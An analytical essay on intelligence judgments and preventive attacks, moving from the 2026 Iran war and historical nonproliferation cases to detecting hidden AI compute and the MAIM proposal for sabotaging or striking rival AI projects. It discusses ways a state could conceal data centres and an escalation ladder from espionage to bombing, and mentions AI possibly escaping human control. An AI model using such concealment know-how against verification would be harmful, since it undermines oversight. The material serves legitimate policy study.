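American officials had good warnings about what a war could achieve. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission*, by a former CIA official, describes Netanyahu arguing in early February that the allies could quickly shatter Iran's forces and perhaps bring down its government. Ratcliffe reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical", and intelligence agencies had warned that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The CIA had also assessed that hardliners might replace Khamenei, according to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*. Trump went to war despite these warnings. His advisers' doubts were mostly about *s* and *C*, which a leader can get wrong even when his agencies have judged *p* well.

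The collapse or surrender that some expected had not happened by July, as Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) notes. The two governments signed a memorandum in mid-June to end the war, but the ceasefire broke down within weeks, according to Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury*. Iran attacked ships in the strait, and the United States struck back. Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reports that talks through Qatari mediators ended in early November without a breakthrough.

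In early December the war continued, though less intensely than in the spring. ABC News (2026) reports in *Iran live updates* that peace talks had stalled, the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claimed control of the strait. In *Fighting With Iran Appears to Escalate Despite U.S. Claims of Calm*, Jeyaretnam (2026) reports that American forces may have suffered more damage there than Washington has disclosed. In *The Iran War*, Schmitt (2026) argues that the United States has won nearly every engagement but is losing the war.

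## Foreseeing what other governments will learn from the attack

An attack on one country can also change what other governments do. After the invasion of Iraq, a government with a secret weapons programme could give it up to avoid being attacked by the United States too, or it could conclude that Saddam fell because he had no bomb and hurry to finish its own.

Either reaction changes the loss *C* in the decision rule. In the earlier example, an attack with a loss of 20 made sense only if the estimate was above 62.5 per cent. Suppose the attack also makes another country 10 percentage points more likely to build a bomb that would do 100 units of harm. That adds 10 to *C* and raises the threshold to 75 per cent. If the attack instead makes the other country 10 points less likely to build one, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

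### Libya gives up its programme

In mid-March 2003, days before the invasion, Libyan envoys told MI6 that their leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was willing to discuss his weapons. Secret talks with British and American officials followed. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors.

Supporters of the war said it had frightened Gaddafi into giving up his weapons programs. The date of his first approach fits their view. Silvio Berlusconi, Italy's prime minister, also reportedly said Gaddafi had told him he was afraid after seeing what happened in Iraq. Vice President Cheney pointed out that Gaddafi's announcement came within a week of Saddam's capture, but the talks had begun nine months earlier.

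Gaddafi also had other reasons to give up his weapons. The UN had imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, and American sanctions were still hurting its oil industry in 2003. Martin Indyk, an American official who took part in secret talks with Libya in 1999, later wrote that the Libyans had offered to discuss their weapons then. Washington wanted to settle the Lockerbie case first. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, counts Libya, Iraq and Iran among the states that offered to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States.

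The nuclear programme was also going badly. Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but had set up only small test groups of centrifuges. In October 2003 Germany and Italy stopped a ship carrying more parts to Libya, so Gaddafi could no longer hope to keep the purchases secret.

The 1999 offer is good evidence that Gaddafi was willing to bargain without an invasion of Iraq. Fear of being invaded himself probably made him act sooner and give up more. He was giving up a programme that was years from producing a bomb, in exchange for an end to his isolation.

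In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. NATO intervened over his treatment of civilians, not over the weapons he had surrendered. But other governments could see that the 2003 bargain had not protected him, and could reasonably doubt that NATO would have bombed a country with nuclear weapons.

### North Korea points to Iraq

Nine days after the invasion began, North Korea's main state newspaper blamed Iraq's "miserable fate" on its decision to open its weapons sites to inspectors, according to AP's *North Korea cites war in ruling out compromise* (2003). It added that North Korea would already have met the same fate if it had accepted similar demands. In early April the government declared that disarming through inspection "does not help avert a war but rather sparks it". The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Week in Review 11 April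 2003* (2003) reports that the government said only a "tremendous military deterrent" could keep the country safe, and that it no longer trusted even the security guarantees it had been demanding from Washington.

That July the state news agency, KCNA (2003), noted that the American information about Iraq's weapons had proved "totally false". This made the example more alarming for North Korea, because it meant that a government could not count on avoiding an invasion by giving up its weapons.

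However, the invasion cannot explain how the nuclear crisis with North Korea started, because the crisis began first. North Korea had been working on plutonium since the 1980s. It expelled inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons. Its withdrawal took effect on 10 April, the day after Baghdad fell. No state had left the treaty before (du Preez and Potter, 2003). North Korea's leaders may well have feared an American attack when they made these decisions, since President Bush had grouped their country with Iraq and Iran in his "axis of evil" speech of January 2002.

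The statements are also propaganda, and a government that had already decided to build a bomb would have found Iraq a convenient excuse. North Korea did keep bargaining, and in September 2005 it agreed in principle to abandon its nuclear weapons in return for energy aid and assurances that the United States would not attack. The agreement soon stalled in disputes over financial sanctions and who should act first, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

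But North Korea has repeated the argument for more than twenty years. During the bombing of Libya in 2011, its foreign ministry said that the West had disarmed Gaddafi in order to attack him. In January 2016, after its fourth nuclear test, it cited Saddam and Gaddafi as rulers who had fallen after giving up their nuclear programmes. In June 2026 Kim Jong-un said that acting as a nuclear state was the only way to cope with an unpredictable world, according to AsiaOne's *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026). The invasion of Iraq gave North Korea's leaders a strong reason not to trade away the bomb, though it probably did not give them the idea of building one.

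### Iran's halt in 2003

In 2007, American agencies judged with high confidence that in autumn 2003 Iran had stopped work on designing a nuclear weapon. The IAEA reached a similar conclusion in 2015, although it found that some work had continued until 2009.

The invasion is an obvious possible cause. By that autumn the United States had armies on both sides of Iran, in Iraq and Afghanistan, which may have frightened Iran into stopping. But the invasion also removed Saddam, Iran's enemy in the war of the 1980s, so Iran lost one of its main reasons for wanting a bomb. If Iran stopped because Saddam was gone, the invasion need not have frightened it.

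The American agencies instead put most weight on international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work. An exile group had revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors visited it the following February. In October 2003, with an IAEA deadline approaching, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections. Those inspections would have made secret weapons work much riskier.

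All these pressures came within about fifteen months, so the date of the halt doesn't show which of them caused it. Iran began restarting its enrichment work in 2005, when American forces were struggling in Iraq and no longer looked ready to invade anyone else. That fits the theory that Iran had feared an invasion. But the talks with the Europeans were also failing by then, and Iran had elected a more hardline president. Iran kept the enrichment programme and, in the American agencies' view, did not restart the weapons work, so it had partly followed both lessons.

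### Osiraq and the programme that followed

Iraq had earlier faced the decision of how to react to a preventive attack. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed its larger French-built reactor at Osiraq before it began operating. Supporters of the raid say it kept Saddam from having a bomb when the United States fought him in 1991.

Reiter (2005) disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Osiraq was a research reactor, poorly suited to making plutonium, and experts disagreed widely about how much it could have made. The table combines their figures with the roughly 5 kilograms of plutonium that a very advanced bomb needs, though Iraq might have needed more.

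| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

Iraq would also have had to do this in front of the French technicians who worked at the reactor every day. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off.

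The raid seems to have made Saddam more determined. That September he brought back Ja'far Diya' Ja'far, a leading nuclear physicist he had jailed in 1979, and reportedly told him that Iraq needed "something to deter them with". According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and 400 million dollars to 7,000 scientists and 10 billion. Ja'far persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor had been destroyed while Iraq worked in secret elsewhere. American agencies did not learn the size of that programme until after the 1991 war.

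Jeremy Tamsett made the best case for the raid. He argued that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Reiter replied that Tamsett had greatly overestimated the reactor's output at 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, and that Iraq was making real progress with centrifuges. By one estimate, Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 if the Gulf War had not stopped it. Even without the raid, Iraq probably would not have had a bomb of either kind by 1991, because it still had to solve other problems, such as shaping the explosives.

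Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources and takes a position between the two views. She agrees that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but concludes that it also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, gave a conflicting account, writing that Saddam had ordered a bomb as early as December 1979. But a former inspector who had written an article with Hamza came to think that Hamza exaggerated his experiences, so Hamza's account is weak evidence against hers.

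Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave Saddam another reason to spend more on weapons, so the programme's growth alone does not show how much the raid mattered. Ja'far's return three months after the raid, and what Saddam reportedly told him, are better evidence. Israel gained some time, but the danger grew and became much harder to detect.

### What other attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

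Political scientists have few cases to compare. Braut-Hegghammer counted only three limited attacks on nuclear sites by 2011: the Allied sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942 and 1943, the bombing of Osiraq, and the bombing of the Syrian reactor in 2007. Many other strikes took place during larger wars, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the bombing from the effect of losing the war.

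Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, drew on a broader set of attacks since 1941, including wartime ones. They found that some attacks had slowed the target's progress, and they identified conditions that helped. The Iraqi and Syrian programmes each depended on one site, which the attacker could find and destroy. Both countries also relied on foreign suppliers, who might be reluctant to help them rebuild. France refused to help Iraq after the 1981 raid, although Reiter thinks France was already becoming stricter. Iran had spread its work over several sites, had hidden at least one and had its own experts, so Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that bombing would work.

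Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis is that an attack's effect depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One partway to making its own bomb material may either give up or continue. A state that can already make the material has the experts to rebuild quickly and powerful officials who want to, so an attack may push it towards a bomb. She names Iran as a country where an attack could have that effect.

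Others expect attacks to deter governments that are only considering a bomb. After the American strikes on Iran in 2025, the strategist Matthew Kroenig argued that any leader starting an illegal programme now had to expect a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* quotes him and disagrees. His claim is hard to test with comparative studies, because a government that quietly decides against a programme leaves little evidence of why.

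### The debate in Iran after the attacks

In October 2025, four months after the first Israeli and American attack, former defence minister Ali Shamkhani said on television that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*.

The second attack, in February 2026, killed Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told President Trump before the war that Khamenei's replacements might be more radical and readier to pursue a bomb. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. American agencies consider Mojtaba more open to nuclear weapons than his father, but Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* reports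 that this assessment relies on material from before the war. The agencies also think that Iranians who want a nuclear deterrent have gained influence.

By autumn Iranian officials were arguing openly about whether to leave the NPT. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had already said in August that the attacks proved the treaty gave no protection. In September a member of parliament proposed leaving it. Another, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that senior officials had ruled this out, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026). He said Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even debating withdrawal could harm the country. In November a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

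Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, still supports a peaceful nuclear programme. In the Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, the former diplomat Kourosh Ahmadi warned that Iran would be more likely to be attacked again while it was building a bomb. But Mohammad Ali Shabani, who edits a news site on the region, said in the same article that Khamenei's policy of staying close to a bomb without building one had left Iranians suffering "for a bomb they didn't have".

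None of this proves that Iran has decided to build a weapon. Rezaei said on 31 October that there was "no new decision", and officials may talk about a bomb to get better terms from Washington. Israeli intelligence reportedly believes that Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges into a mountain near Natanz, where it has not admitted inspectors. Iran says it has declared all its nuclear work. If the centrifuges are there, Iran may have moved them to make a bomb or only to protect them from American bombers, much as Iraq's obstruction could have several explanations. But public argument in Iran has moved a long way towards favouring a bomb, and Iranians give the attacks as the main reason.

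### When governments give up and when they hurry

A government that fears attack can compare the risk of being attacked before it finishes building a bomb with the risk of being attacked after it gives up. Suppose each year of building carries a 10 per cent risk of attack, or 3 per cent if the government hides the work well, and that a finished bomb ends the danger. The risk of an attack before the bomb is ready is then as follows.

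| Years needed to finish | Building openly | Building in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 27% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |

If the government trusts a promise that nobody will attack once it disarms, it might put the risk of being attacked after giving up its weapons programme at 5 per cent. Giving up is then safer in every case except a secret programme with one year left. If the government has just watched the invasion of a country that had no weapons of mass destruction, it might put that risk at 30 per cent. Giving up is then safer only if the programme has ten years left and cannot be hidden.

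The invasion of Iraq probably raised both risks. It showed that the United States would attack a country it suspected of building weapons, and it later became clear that not having them was no protection. The comparison leaves out the cost of a programme and any other use for a bomb, but it helps explain why governments reacted so differently.

Libya was years from a bomb, could no longer hide its purchases, and was willing to trust the deal it was offered. In 2003 Iran was also years away, inspectors had found its main plant, and the Europeans were offering talks. North Korea was much closer, since American agencies thought it already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Its conventional weapons also meant that an attack would bring heavy losses even before it finished a bomb.

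By late 2026 Iran had more in common with North Korea than with Libya. It probably still had most of the uranium it had enriched to 60 per cent, and it had a site that bombs might not reach. Its enemies had also attacked it twice while it was negotiating with Washington, so its leaders had little reason to trust an American promise.

Ahmadi's warning is still a strong argument for restraint. The United States and Israel watch Iran far more closely than anyone watched Libya, and they have shown that they will bomb it. If Iran's leaders think a year of building would carry a 50 per cent risk of another attack, giving up looks safer to them even if they think it would leave a 30 per cent risk.

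## Judging whether a suspected hidden AI project exists

Governments could soon have to make similar judgments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that very capable AI systems could help terrorists build weapons or could escape human control, and they have proposed international agreements to limit the development of such systems. A state might sign an agreement and keep developing them in secret. Even without an agreement, a government might suspect a rival of hiding an AI project.

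Developers *train* an AI model by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips. They then *serve* it, which means using chips to answer customers' requests. Researchers call the chips and the data centres that house them *compute*. They often measure it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia.

### What outsiders can observe

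Chips are easiest to track at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

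Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number roughly limits the size of any hidden cluster, but only if the known owners still have the chips they bought. Investigators who know who owns the chips may still not know where they are. Epoch AI had found the buildings housing only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

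Satellite images can show large sites under construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists signs to look for, including big flat-roofed halls, electrical substations, gas turbines and rows of cooling equipment. Such images are good for checking claims about a known site but much less useful for finding one that nobody has mentioned. In April 2025, for example, a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced that a data centre's steel structure was complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations.

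Large sites also use a lot of electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, allows more for cooling, which would raise the figure to about 160 megawatts. Almost all of this power turns into heat, so Epoch AI estimates a site's power use by counting the cooling units and fans in satellite pictures. TechSpot reports that the estimate can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn.

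A hidden project would also need people, any of whom might reveal it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers worldwide could help advance the most capable models, so an intelligence agency could watch for well-known ones changing jobs or dropping out of sight. Data centres need technicians too. Parshall expects about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, which would mean more than 6,000 repairs a year at a site with 100,000 chips.

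### How detection changes with size

The table condenses Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. The power figures allow 1 to 1.3 kilowatts (kW) for each chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Prospects of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large halls, substations and cooling plant | Good. Hiding it would be difficult but not impossible. |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | Fairly good, unless the owner hides it deliberately |
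| 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | 100–130 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |

The drop below 10,000 chips relies heavily on one test of a program that looked for data centres in satellite pictures. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is thin evidence and that intelligence agencies may do better. They are also unsure how much an owner could hide by trying. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only under demanding conditions.

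Investigators could find much smaller sites in a country that gave them honest data from its power grid. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s use about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American homes. British Columbia's electricity company had to find about 4,000 cannabis farms that were each stealing roughly that much. It compared the power entering each part of the grid with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the thefts by more than 80 per cent.

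A careful operator would put the chips inside a factory or office that already used far more power than the chips need. About 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips each. The operator would need about 130 such sites to carry out a training run of 10²⁶ calculations within two years. Inspectors who visited fewer than 3,000 randomly chosen sites a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the operator's sites. Only about fifty industrial sites use enough power to hide 20,000 chips, so inspectors could visit them all.

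These results are encouraging for a government policing its own companies, or for countries that have agreed to let inspectors in, but they are little help against a rival that controls both the meters and access to its facilities.

### One building, two uses

Analysts could have learned most of what they needed to know about Iraq's aluminium tubes by measuring them and comparing them with a rocket. They could learn how much computing a data centre can do by measuring it, but not what the computing is for.

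| | Iraq's tubes | An AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected use | Centrifuge rotors | Training a dangerous model |
| Ordinary use | Rocket bodies | Serving customers or training other models |
| Do the two uses need different equipment? | Yes. The sizes differ, and centrifuges need many other special parts. | No. The chips, building and power supply can be the same. |
| What changing the use involves | Cutting and machining every tube | Running different software |
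| Best evidence of the use | Dimensions and matching parts | Records of what the chips have run |

The dispute would therefore be more like the one over Iran's intentions in 2025. A satellite picture cannot show how many chips are in a finished data hall, which model they are or what they are used for. TechSpot quotes Epoch AI's warning that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

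A data centre's power use fluctuates differently when it is training a model than when it is serving one, and Parshall says the difference is visible even from some distance along the grid. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be reliable against a state determined to disguise its work. Even telling training from serving might not be enough, because companies are trying to automate AI research. Chips that appear to be serving an existing model could be running thousands of copies of it to design the next one.

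Inspectors inside the building could do better. They could count the chips, ask for records of every job, rerun a sample of the jobs on computers they trust, and then add up the hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 7 million of them were used, only 200,000 are left, far too few for a forbidden run that needs 10 million.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to verify compliance without revealing a company's secrets, using security features in the chips or separate devices that record the data passing between them. Much of this technology has not been built yet or has not been tested against a determined cheat. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are simpler and could start sooner, but the paper notes that their value depends on how many people know about a hidden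 project and how loyal they are.

Scher suggests that guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families might encourage them to come forward. It probably would, but Curveball was seeking asylum when he described germ factories that did not exist. A government that offers asylum for information should expect some invented stories and will need officers who can vet the people telling them.

### Research that needs only a few chips

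Some important AI research needs very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

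But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips. A hidden laboratory could find a better training method with one server, but it would usually need a much larger site to train a powerful model with it. An estimate should judge separately whether the laboratory exists and whether the large site exists, just as the claim that Iraq had a few containers of anthrax was separate from the claim that it had a working germ factory.

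### What to conclude from an empty search

As with Iraq, a search that finds nothing should lower an estimate more if it had a good chance of finding a program that existed. For AI, that chance depends mostly on the size of the site. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a rival has a hidden site of a given size, and her agency then searches and finds nothing. The chances of missing the site are invented for illustration.

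| Suspected site | Chance that the search would miss it | Estimate after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 31% |
| 100 | 99% | 33% |

If she thinks the rival could have built the largest site underground, she might raise the chance that the search would miss it from 10 to 50 per cent. The same search would then lower her estimate that the project exists to 20 per cent instead of 5.

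Officials could easily misuse this table in either direction. An official who wants to relax could cite the empty search as evidence that the rival has no secret AI work, although it barely changes the chance of a small laboratory. An official who suspected a huge site might respond to the empty search by suspecting a hundred small ones instead. That is possible, but it is a new claim that needs its own starting estimate and evidence, because a network of small sites would need more technicians, hosts and people keeping quiet.

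The risk from missing small sites may also grow. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that better methods will reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, so a project that needs 100,000 chips today might later need only 10,000.

### Recent disputes over chips

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources in reporting that DeepSeek was developing a model with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. According to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the sources said the chips had passed inspection in data centres in other countries before someone took them apart and shipped them to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* reports that Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom" data centres.

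In February 2026 a senior American official made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that the official would not say how the government knew, but said the government believed DeepSeek would remove the technical signs of the chips it had used.

The official may have had excellent evidence, but outsiders could not judge it. The remark about removing the signs resembles the CIA's explanation for why inspectors never found Iraq's germ trucks. If DeepSeek was certain to remove the signs, their absence would not be evidence either way.

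In November 2026 researchers reported traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Developers therefore do not always remove such traces. But the traces do not show that anyone smuggled the chips into China, because Chinese companies may have used chips in overseas data centres.

A dispute over Megaspeed offers more physical evidence. The Singapore company was founded in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China and says that inspections by American and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia found no violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). But Stanciuc's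 *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) reports large imports after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading an export control investigation into the company. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

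In late November Bloomberg found filings for two loans that described Blackwell equipment in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed. One borrower offered a rack of 72 chips as collateral and gave its serial number, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A serial number is much better evidence than an unnamed official's claim, because Nvidia can check where it sent the rack. But the filings do not show that Megaspeed supplied the rack, and a large secret project would need far more than 72 chips.

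Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary widely. In 2025 Bloomberg found plans for Chinese data centres that would use more than 115,000 banned chips, while two senior Biden administration officials thought all of China had about 25,000. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* adds that nobody had proved the developers could get the chips. In *Chip smuggling*, Epoch AI counts public allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and thinks the true total is higher.

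All these disputes are about breaking export rules. A company that smuggles chips has a reason to hide where it got them, even if it uses them for an ordinary product. DeepSeek was about to release the model the official described.

There is less evidence of a secret state project. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, suggests that a Chinese military complex may hide a data centre for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Webster acknowledges there is no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but adds that China would try to conceal any sign of such a programme. The likelihood of concealment is a fair reason not to dismiss the idea, but it isn't evidence that the programme exists.

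### An illustrative case

Suppose a rival state has bought 50,000 H100-equivalents and nobody knows where they went. Satellites show a new windowless building with gas turbines that could supply about 65 MW, roughly what that many chips would need. An engineer then defects and says he helped train a secret military model there. The rival refuses to let anyone visit.

An analyst puts the chance of a secret training project at 10 per cent before considering any of this evidence. She then estimates how likely each piece would be with and without such a project. All the numbers are invented.

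| Evidence | With a secret project | Without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained chip purchases | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| The building, given the purchases | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| The defector's story | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| No sign of leading researchers moving there | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Refusal to allow a visit | 95% | 95% | 1 |

The building is weak evidence because 50,000 chips need to be housed whatever their use, and ordinary data centres often have no windows and sometimes have their own turbines. The refusal is not evidence of a hidden project, since the rival would also want to protect a commercial site from spies. Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives 4.8, which raises the odds of a hidden project from 1:9 to about 1:2, a probability of about 35 per cent.

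The next table shows how her estimate would change if she made each of the mistakes that analysts made about Iraq.

| Mistake | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The rival's last model surprised her agency, so she starts at one in three instead of 10 per cent. | 71% |
| She asks only whether the chips and building *could* train a secret model, and gives them a combined ratio of 8 instead of 2.4. | 64% |
| An allied agency sends a report based on the same defector, and she counts it as a second witness. | 62% |
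| She assumes that an innocent rival would be only half as likely to refuse a visit. | 52% |
| She decides the rival must be hiding its researchers, and ignores the lack of any sign of them. | 44% |
| She makes all five mistakes. | 99% |

Few people would notice any one of these mistakes. A reviewer who corrected only the double-counted defector would still leave her at 96 per cent. Similarly, Colin Powell's staff removed many weak claims from his speech without changing its conclusion.

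Her agency could also mislead its readers without changing the 35 per cent. It might write that it has "high confidence" the rival has enough chips, power and engineers to train a secret model. That would be true even if the rival were using them to serve customers, but a busy minister might read it as high confidence that a secret project exists.

The analyst's best next step would be to question the defector. She could ask him to draw the hall and compare his drawing with pictures taken before the building had a roof, which the Federation of American Scientists notes can reveal some of a data centre's inner layout. A match would help, but he might have seen the same pictures, since companies sell them to anyone. At most, it would show that he had been inside, which was also the most the CIA could confirm about Curveball. Records of the jobs the chips had run would be far more useful, because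 specialists could rerun some of the jobs and see whether the results matched.

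## Deciding whether to strike a suspected AI project

Suppose the analyst never gets those records and still puts the chance of a secret training project at 35 per cent. Her government could keep watching the site, sabotage it or bomb it. Some strategists want governments to prepare for all three, and hope that the threat of an attack would stop rivals from building the most dangerous AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

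The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It concerns *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that other states would therefore disable such a project before it was finished, and that a government that expected this would have little reason to start one.

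Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state attacks preventively, before its rival has finished the project, whereas nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote after the American attacks of June 2025 and before those of February 2026.

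Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks, from the least to the most severe.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, breaking into employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a trained model, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling data centres or power plants |
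| Military strikes | Bombing data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, and they suggest several ways to keep a dispute from reaching that point. Governments should tell each other what the steps of escalation are, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They should also let inspectors in, so that a rival can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff between rival states to last for some years, not decades.

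In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international ban on developing the most advanced AI, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, recommended in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). His options included military strikes, which he called the most dangerous choice and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, called the idea of striking data centres for what they might do in future "the height of recklessness".

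### Where to draw the line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can advance in steps so small that its rival never sees a clear moment to act.

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their own successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A company may already have AI systems writing software on their own, and would need to change little to use them for AI research. Even developers, who know more than a foreign intelligence service would, can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model's abilities can grow after training.

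Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a threat does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested them by shutting down the power grid.

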